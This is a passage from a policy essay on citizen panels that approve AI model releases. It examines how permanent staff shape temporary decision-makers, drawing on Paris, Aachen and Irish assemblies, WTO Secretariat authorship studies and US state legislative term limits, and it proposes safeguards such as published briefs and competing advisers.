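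A group can also improve the institution for later groups, even if they have no members in common. The third Paris assembly proposed 20 measures on citizen participation, including permanent assemblies in the city's districts, and the city council adopted its proposal in 2025. A departing release panel could recommend a clearer rating scale or a better way to question experts, and the next panel would benefit without having to follow the earlier panel's judgment on any particular system.

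Paris also changed who could be a member. It recruited the first assembly from the electoral rolls. Since the second, 80 members have come from those rolls, 15 have been residents from outside the European Union, and five have been aged 16 or 17. If these two assemblies had answered the same question differently, the new eligibility rules could have caused the difference even if nobody in Paris had changed their mind. A precedent register should therefore record how organisers recruited each panel, so that later readers do not mistake the effect of a recruitment change for a shift in public opinion.

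Aachen began its permanent assembly in 2023 and holds a new lottery every year. For the 2025 assembly on transport, it wrote to 3,500 people and planned to select 56 of those who responded. According to *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, a Citizens' Secretariat in the city administration is responsible for the assembly's continuity, the independence of the procedure, and the quality and implementation of the results. This gives later assemblies staff who know what earlier ones did. But those staff must also protect the assembly's independence from the administration they work for, and help judge whether that administration has carried out the results.

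### Continuity through Irish civil servants

Ireland has held a series of assemblies without giving them a permanent legal basis. In *Gatekeepers or Guardians*, Saintraint (2026) describes how a Constitutional Convention of politicians and citizens led to five Citizens' Assemblies, with recommendations on 18 topics over about a decade. The prime minister appoints a chair and a secretary, who share decisions about how an assembly will work, and civil servants organise it.

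These officials have carried lessons from one assembly to the next. Those working on the assemblies about biodiversity loss and a mayor for Dublin arranged for the state to run the lottery, which earlier assemblies had outsourced. They opened the draw to residents without Irish citizenship when the topic did not involve the constitution. They also secured payment for members after feedback from previous chairs. Saintraint suggests that the lack of fixed legal rules may have made such improvements easier.

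Critics of the Irish model say that relying on civil servants discourages new ideas and makes each assembly resemble the last. Some also worry that chairs influence the outcome through the experts they select. An OECD guideline recommends that the people running an assembly be separate from the authority that commissioned it, which is hard to reconcile with the prime minister choosing its leaders. The present government has decided not to hold an assembly, and experienced staff may take their knowledge with them as they move to other jobs.

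Civil servants interviewed by Saintraint and Jane Suiter, another researcher, defended their role in running assemblies. They argued that it should not be controversial because the public already trusts them to run core institutions. Saintraint adds that Ireland has no specialist firms for this work, and that hiring British contractors would be politically sensitive. Paying outside companies could also prevent the government from building its own expertise.

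This is a good argument for letting officials organise the lottery, the venues and the records, but a less convincing one for letting them choose the experts. Officials run elections, but they do not decide which specialists voters hear. The conflict of interest could be greater when panels approve AI releases, since the government might want to buy the AI system under review or want a domestic company to succeed.

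### What overlap has preserved

The best evidence for overlapping terms comes from how decisions are followed up. In Ostbelgien, Council members press ministers about recommendations from assemblies that have already dissolved. A release system would need something similar for conditional approvals, because a panel that required a developer to limit access would usually leave office before anyone knew whether the developer had complied. Staff could do most of the checking, but former panel members could better explain the condition's purpose.

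Knowledge of how to run the process has also survived changes of membership. Many of Ostbelgien's early recommendations repeated existing policies or were too vague to become law. Organisers responded by encouraging members to give reasons for each recommendation, so that politicians could act on the idea even if they could not use the wording. Velghe and colleagues also think the Council is gradually developing good habits of deliberation.

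It is hard to tell how much of this is due to overlap. Parliament appointed Anna Stuers as Permanent Secretary in 2019, and a Mehr Demokratie article covering events in 2026 still describes her as holding the post. By then, all the Council's original members should have left. Ireland improved its procedures through civil servants, and Paris by revising its rules between assemblies. Overlapping terms may help, but permanent staff and written rules can evidently pass on much of the same knowledge.

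None of these cases shows whether overlap preserves standards of judgment, such as how much risk a panel will accept. Ostbelgien's assemblies have considered subjects as different as digital participation, integration and the skills school students need. Advice on schools cannot conflict with advice on digital access in the way that approving one AI system can conflict with refusing a similar one. The assemblies that gave this advice also did not have overlapping terms, so their advice would not show the effect of overlap even if the topics had been similar.

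The citizens' jury in Konstanz, in southern Germany, is a closer match. Mehr Demokratie reports that the city has drawn a new jury in each round to decide which residents' proposals receive money from its participatory budget. If an applicant proposed much the same project in two years, the city's records might show whether the second jury followed the first. Because these juries share no members, they could provide a baseline for measuring the effect of overlapping terms.

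A city with such a fund could run the comparison itself by giving the same applications to two juries, one with all new members and one with two-thirds of its members from the previous year. The applications would include some projects that the previous jury had already judged. If the jury with returning members matched the earlier decisions more often, overlap would be preserving a standard as well as knowledge of the procedure. The city would have to repeat this over several years or with several pairs of juries, because a single pair could differ by chance. It would also need reliable funding, since Konstanz has no reason to convene a jury in a year when it has no money to allocate.

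## Permanent staff beside temporary decision-makers

In Ostbelgien and Ireland, officials who stayed in their posts helped new assemblies learn from earlier ones. A release panel would depend on its secretariat even more, because its members would leave sooner. If panels made 20 decisions a year and changed every three months, a member would take part in about five decisions, while a staff lawyer who stayed eight years would work on 160. The lawyer would have no vote, but would know far more than any member about what earlier panels had done and would choose how much of it to pass on.

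### How staff could decide without a vote

Suppose the September panel approved Fable 5.1 because its safeguards blocked dangerous biology tasks, and refused Mythos 5.1 because it could help people make weapons. A new panel meets in November to consider Mythos 5.2. Staff could influence this decision, or later ones, at each of these steps:

| Staff task | A choice that favours refusal | A choice that favours release |
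|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Hear Mythos 5.2 before Fable 5.2 | Hear Fable 5.2 first, so that members have already approved a close relative |
| Framing the question | "What has changed since the refusal in September?" | "Should vetted researchers have access?" |
| Choosing experts | Open with a specialist in biological weapons | Open with a vaccine researcher who wants to use the model |
| Naming precedents | Put the Mythos 5.1 refusal at the front of the file | Put the Fable 5.1 approval there |
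| Explaining past practice | Tell newcomers that earlier panels took any help with weapons seriously | Tell them that earlier panels asked how much the help added to published sources |
| Drafting the reasons for a refusal | Cite weapons help alone, which binds more later cases | Cite weapons help together with a fault that the developer can repair |

A fair-minded official could defend any of these choices. Some case has to come first, and the weapons specialist and the vaccine researcher both know things the panel needs to hear. But members who see only the option staff chose cannot judge what difference another would have made.

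Under presumptive precedent, a panel must justify departing from the earlier decision it treats as relevant. Staff who choose which precedent to put forward therefore decide which answer takes less work. If the panel starts from the Mythos refusal, it must justify an approval, and if it starts from the Fable approval, it must justify a refusal.

Staff leave the least evidence when they explain past practice. For example, a new panel member asks during a break what earlier panels meant by "meaningful help" with a weapon, and an official answers from memory. Nobody records the answer in the register, and no former member is there to correct it.

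The effects of small staff choices can add up. Suppose the informed public is evenly divided over Mythos 5.2, and five staff choices each move support two percentage points towards release, raising it from 50% to 60%. The chance of approval rises from 50% to 85% on a panel of 25, and to 98% on a panel of 101, even though every member has voted freely and no single choice looks decisive. The two-point effect is an assumption, and the choices would partly cancel out if staff did not all lean the same way.

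### Who writes the World Trade Organization's rulings

The best measurements of staff influence on temporary decision-makers come from the World Trade Organization (WTO). When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three hears the dispute, issues a report and dissolves. Most panellists are current or former trade diplomats who do the work part-time. Lawyers from the WTO's permanent Secretariat assist them.

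Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *Who Guards the "Guardians of the System"?* (2022), list eight ways in which Secretariat staff take part, from setting the timetable to joining the panel's private deliberations. Staff write an "issues paper" that sets out the facts, the arguments, the legal questions and the past rulings they consider relevant. Panellists receive it before they first meet, and nobody outside the panel and the Secretariat sees it. Staff also draft questions for the panellists to ask, and they propose possible panellists, a form of influence that a properly run lottery would remove.

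In *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, Pauwelyn and Pelc used stylometry, which identifies authors by their writing habits, to find out who writes the reports. Their data came from the WTO's first ten years, 1995 to 2005, when it still published the names of the staff assigned to each dispute. They analysed only the legal reasoning in each report, not the summaries of facts and arguments.

Their first method compared each pair of reports using a Jaccard coefficient, which divides what two texts have in common by everything that appears in either. The score ranges from 0 for texts that share nothing to 1 for identical texts. They then asked whether two reports were more alike when they shared a panellist or when they shared a member of staff.

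Across more than 5,000 pairs of reports, shared staff had about three times as much effect on similarity as shared panellists. The predicted similarity is about 0.058 for two reports with nobody in common, 0.068 with one shared panellist, and 0.093 with one shared member of staff. Once the researchers allowed for the subject of each dispute, the effect of shared panellists was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of shared staff remained strong, and it also held when they allowed for disputes that involved the same governments.

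Their second method compared reports with texts that panellists and staff had written elsewhere. For each candidate they collected at least two academic works with no co-author, and removed trade jargon so that a shared topic would not be counted as a shared style. The program then compared short strings of words or letters and scored each candidate from 0 to 1, according to the proportion of comparisons in which the report was closer to that person's writing than to anyone else's.

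There were enough texts to test 23 disputes. Pauwelyn and Pelc ran four versions of the test, using strings of one word, two words, three characters and four characters. Of the 69 results clear enough to identify an author, 62 pointed to staff and seven to panellists. These results came from repeated tests of the same 23 disputes, so they are weaker evidence than results from 69 separate reports would be. As a check, the researchers also ran 1,248 tests comparing reports with people who had not worked on them, and the program wrongly identified an author in 1.4% of these.

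The selection of disputes may have understated the role of staff because it included only those in which the panel's chair had published academic work. Such a chair is probably more inclined to draft legal reasoning than a typical diplomat.

Staff did the most drafting in the most important disputes. Governments that are not parties to a case can join it, and sometimes declare a "systemic interest", meaning that they care about its effect on the trade rules in general. In disputes where they did so, the highest staff score was 0.23 higher on average, and the highest panellist score was 0.34 lower. Staff scores were also higher in disputes with more legal claims or more governments joining.

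Later panels relied more on the reports that staff had done most to write. This correlation is based on only 37 observations, and Pauwelyn and Pelc warn that it may not be causal, since difficult cases may both need more staff help and be the ones later panels need to cite. Either explanation is troubling for a precedent register. Members might write their own reasons for a routine upgrade but turn to staff for the first model that can help make a weapon, and that decision would guide more later panels than all the routine ones combined.

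### Why governments paired diplomats with permanent lawyers

Until the 1980s, the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, settled disputes through panels that had no legal staff. This arrangement began to fail as cases became more complicated. A group of 1976 rulings on tax systems took five years to settle, and a 1981 ruling on soybean oil in Spain contained plain legal mistakes. Even Spain, which had won, worried about what the ruling would mean for later cases, and the member governments agreed to reject it.

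Governments kept the diplomats rather than replacing them with professional judges, and created an office of lawyers to work beside them. Pauwelyn and Pelc argue that this was a compromise, because governments wanted panellists sensitive to their political interests but also wanted predictable, consistent rulings without blatant errors. On this account, the lawyers were there more to check the panellists on the governments' behalf than to assist them.

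Designers of a release system will face a similar choice. They will want members of the public because a lottery gives everyone a chance to take part, and permanent staff because people new to the subject will make mistakes and contradict one another. If staff reduce contradictions by steering panels towards earlier decisions, limiting the staff's influence will probably make decisions somewhat less consistent.

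The GATT's legal office began with three people. By 2018 it had grown into three units with 90 permanent staff, 14% of the WTO's workforce. Frieder Roessler, the office's first director, recalled that panels at first accepted its lawyers as unavoidable, then found them useful and finally indispensable. A new secretariat could therefore seem harmless in its early years and later become powerful without any change in its formal duties.

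Longer terms for decision-makers did not prevent this. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, had its own staff and seven members who served four-year terms, renewable once. In its early years the members did most of the drafting. But Pauwelyn and Pelc report that the difference in experience grew as members came and went and the staff remained. In December 2019 the body's chair called for its staff director, who had held the post since 2006, to resign, and accused him of guiding members towards his own views. The accusation came during a bitter dispute, when the Appellate Body was collapsing because the United States had blocked new appointments.

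A preference for agreement can also give staff more influence. According to Pauwelyn and Pelc, adjudicators who want to avoid dissents may turn to the Secretariat for a position they can all accept. A citizen panel that aims for consensus may do the same. If 12 members favour approving Mythos 5.2 and 13 favour refusing it, the official who suggests a compromise late on the last day may have more influence than any panel member.

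### Whether the writer is also the decision-maker

In his reply, *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, Armin Steinbach objects that a text's style does not show whose ideas it contains or how staff and panellists reached them. The report will be in the lawyer's style whether the panellist settles every point and asks the lawyer to write it up or simply signs whatever the lawyer writes.

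This objection is correct. Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that panellists may control the outcome, and their results do not show that any government won or lost a case because of staff. But the objection does not show that panellists were in charge either. Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, write that staff lawyers must follow a panel's instructions even when they disagree. Marceau has worked in the Secretariat, so she knows the practice first-hand but has an interest in defending it. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the issues papers and deliberations remain secret.

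Authorship still matters when later panels use the text as a precedent. Suppose all 25 members of the September panel wanted to refuse Mythos 5.1, and staff wrote the reasons. The members decided the refusal, but if the staff chose to cite only weapons help, the staff decided that a successor with the same advantages would be refused too, which the members may never have discussed. Stylometry, which is poor evidence of who decided a case, is therefore better evidence of who shaped the rules for later ones.

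The critics also defend staff influence itself. Steinbach argues that public power can draw legitimacy from impartial, expert administration as well as from accountable politicians and judges, so an assertive secretariat working under the panellists' direction is desirable. In *Some Remarks on "Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?"*, a comment on an earlier version of the research, Kuijper recalls that as director of the WTO's legal office he constantly worried that panels might treat like cases differently. He considers preventing this part of an international civil servant's duty. Governments seem to value the service. Marceau and Venkataraman report that when the Secretariat was short of staff and suggested that some disputes go ahead without staff support, the governments chose to wait.

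That preference may not carry over to release panels. Governments created the WTO's system, know how it works and use it repeatedly. A release panel would ask the public to accept a decision because people like themselves had made it. Its authority would suffer more than the WTO's if the public learned that officials had in effect made the decision, even a good one.

Kuijper also doubts that staff impose a single view. Panels disagreed with the Appellate Body for years over "zeroing", a method of calculating whether a company sells abroad at unfairly low prices. But different units advised the panels and the Appellate Body, so the dispute also fits with each body following its own staff.

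Kuijper's remedy is to appoint stronger adjudicators and pay them properly. WTO panellists who work for governments receive only 300 Swiss francs a day. In the highest courts of continental Europe, he notes, permanent officials assist judges who often have more experience than the officials do, so neither side dominates. A lottery cannot select citizen panellists for experience, but a release system could still pay them well and give them enough time to read the evidence themselves.

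### Forced turnover in US state legislatures

Term limits in American state legislatures show what happens to an institution when its most experienced members have to leave. Twenty-one states adopted limits in the early 1990s, and 15 still had them in 2011, ranging from six to 12 years. In Michigan's lower house, 60% of members were new in 1998. Critics predicted that power would move to those who stayed: governors, civil servants, lobbyists and the legislatures' own staff.

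*Term Limits in State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and Powell, 2000) surveyed nearly 3,000 legislators in all 50 states in 1995, when term limits were only beginning to take effect. It concluded that power seemed to be moving from majority party leaders to governors and "possibly legislative staffers". *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) repeated the survey in 2002, after the limits had removed many members. It found that governors and the bureaucracy had gained influence over legislation, while party leaders and committee chairs had lost it.

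Other groups of witnesses largely agree about the executive branch. *On the Outside Looking In* reports that lobbyists in five states with term limits said influence had moved from the legislature towards governors and agencies. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) describes a study by three organisations that support state lawmakers, which also found that the executive had gained influence, most visibly over budgets. Those organisations had a reason to dislike a weaker legislature. However, *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) cites an analysis of several states' budget records, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, that also found a significant loss of legislative independence.

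The findings on the legislatures' own staff are much less clear. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators with limited terms tend to hire more experienced staff. In California, bills became broader and more complex after term limits took effect, perhaps because new members relied on staff to draft them. Neither change proves that staff decided the bills' aims. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that legislatures with term limits produce different policies from those without them.

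Some accounts find that staff gained nothing from term limits. The Cato Institute, which supports limited government, concluded from early research that term limits had not strengthened legislative staffs, state bureaucracies or interest groups. The Commonwealth Foundation, an advocacy group in Pennsylvania, points out that Ohio, Michigan, Florida and California cut their legislative staffs after adopting limits and employ far fewer people than Pennsylvania, which has no limits. Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, a set of anonymous student notes on an early version of the 2002 survey, reports that staff had roughly the same influence in states with and without limits. The notes deserve little weight because they also report no difference for bureaucrats, which contradicts the published article.

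The surveys recorded who legislators and lobbyists thought had influence, while the Commonwealth Foundation counted employees. The survey answers may reflect the public argument over term limits. A smaller staff may have less influence in total, but each remaining official may matter more to a newcomer who has nobody else to ask. Comparisons between states may also mislead, because states that adopted limits may have had stronger governors to begin with.

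The evidence is therefore fairly good that forced turnover strengthens the executive branch, but weak that it strengthens a legislature's own employees. So it could matter whether a release panel's secretariat belongs to a government regulator or answers to the panel. Regulator staff would resemble the agencies that gained power and could pursue the regulator's policy, while the panel's own staff would resemble legislative employees, whose gains are in doubt.

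Citizen panels would probably depend on others more than these legislatures do. Most legislators who replaced members forced out by term limits were experienced politicians planning further careers. Even the strictest limits gave them six years to learn, whereas a panel member might have three months.

### How to tell help from control

Staff *help* a panel when they save members work without changing what the panel decides or why. They *influence* it when an equally careful official who made different choices would have led it to a different decision or different reasons. They *control* it when members almost always do what staff want, even when they would otherwise have chosen differently. Influence is unavoidable because somebody has to summarise the evidence, but if staff controlled the panel, citizens would no longer be making the decisions.

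Researchers could look for staff control by recording how often members change staff drafts. They should count changes to the result, the reason or the conditions, and ignore grammar corrections. A low rate could mean that members are passive or that staff listened well, so researchers would also need to know what members wanted before they saw the draft. An unchanged draft suggests passivity if members' private notes cite weapons help but the draft cites the test-environment incident, and suggests that staff listened well if the notes and the draft agree.

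Researchers could also count how often panels reject staff advice. As with the lists of experts in Ostbelgien, if panels always accept the advice, that might mean only that it was good. Small samples add to the uncertainty, since a panel that accepts staff advice 20 times out of 20 could still have a true rejection rate as high as 14%.

A stronger test would keep some of the advice secret. Before each hearing, staff would write down the decision they recommend and seal it. A coin toss would determine whether members read it. Suppose panels reach the recommended decision in 60% of cases when the advice stays sealed and in 90% when they read it. Staff and citizens would then agree 60% of the time without the recommendation, and reading it would raise agreement by 30 points. Detecting a difference that large would take about 64 decisions, or a little over three years at 20 a year. The test would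 miss any influence that staff had through the rest of the file.

To measure that influence, organisers could give two sets of panels different briefs on the same release. The briefs should differ only in matters that staff control, such as the order of the evidence, the wording of the question and the precedent at the front. Both should contain the same facts, because it would be unfair to call it manipulation when members respond to different facts.

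Researchers would need about 25 panels of 25 people for each brief, or 1,250 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 55% support for Mythos 5.2 with one brief and 45% with the other. A cheaper pilot could compare private votes cast before discussion, as in the proposed experiment on precedents. A ten-point gap would show that whoever writes the brief influences the result. They would control it if nearly everyone who read one brief voted to approve and nearly everyone who read the other voted to refuse.

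### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to publish the brief with its writers' names. Readers could then notice if one official's cases usually ended in approval. Pauwelyn and Pelc could study the WTO only because it published staff names until about 2004. They recommend publishing names again and showing the issues papers at least to member governments, and Marceau and Venkataraman agree that publishing names would help. However, named officials are easier to lobby or threaten, and they may write blander briefs to avoid criticism. Publishing names also does not address advice that staff give aloud.

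Members could settle the reasons themselves. They would vote on which facts decided the case, and whether each would have been enough alone, before anyone drafted a text. They would then check the staff's draft against that vote. This would protect the reasons, which are the part of the decision that binds later panels. The process might take half a day of a five-day hearing, and the reasons might be less precise than a lawyer's. Staff would also have to record disagreements among members rather than smooth them over.

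A panel could receive two briefs, one making the best case for release and the other the best case against it. Members would then see which experts, comparisons and precedents each side had left out. Competing briefs require two teams and give members more to read. They can also make a weak argument look as respectable as a strong one, and the decision may depend on which team writes better. Randomly assigning staff to the two sides in each case would at least prevent the best writers from always arguing the same side.

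Another safeguard is to have different people advise the panel and keep the register. An adviser hired for one panel could search the register independently and challenge the keeper's choice of precedents. Pauwelyn and Pelc have proposed something similar for the WTO, with law clerks attached to particular panels. The adviser would cost another salary and would start with little more experience than the members. Kuijper opposes personal clerks for Appellate Body members because each member would probably choose somebody from the same country and legal tradition. A release system could avoid this problem by assigning advisers by lottery from a qualified pool.

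Splitting the staff can serve outside interests too. The United States pressed for a separate WTO unit to advise on disputes over anti-dumping duties and subsidies, which were politically sensitive for its industries. Roessler feared that the split would make rulings less consistent, though he later accepted it as a way to accommodate a powerful government. AI developers could likewise lobby for a separate office to handle their most valuable models, arguing that the work needs specialists.

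Fixed terms for staff would prevent one official from becoming the only person who remembers how the system works. Pauwelyn and Pelc suggest eight years, the longest that an Appellate Body member could serve. But with a new panel every three months, an official could still advise 32 panels in that time. Shorter terms would lose more knowledge. The American evidence suggests that when experienced people have to leave, influence tends to move to those who stay, who in a release system would include the developers' lawyers, the testing companies and the government. Staggered departures and a good written record would reduce the loss of knowledge but not prevent it.

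Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, would go further and divide the work among several bodies chosen by lot. In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013), he proposes that one body set the agenda, others develop proposals, and a large, short-lived jury hear the arguments and vote by secret ballot. Separate bodies would make the procedural rules and supervise the staff. No group could write a proposal, choose the procedure and then approve its own work.

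In a release system, one group of citizens might choose the question and the experts for Mythos 5.2, another might hear the evidence and vote, and a third might supervise the secretariat and investigate complaints about its briefs. This would transfer several of the tasks in the table from officials to citizens. It would also need perhaps three times as many people, and each handover would lengthen the developer's wait.

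The supervising group would need longer terms than the others, since its members would have to see several briefs before they could recognise a slanted one. It might also attract the most committed volunteers, as the Council in Ostbelgien did. Someone would have to arrange the handovers, explain to each group what the others had done, and keep the records. Dividing the work among more bodies could leave the secretariat as the only one that understood the whole process, unless the citizens who supervised the staff had time and money to investigate for themselves.
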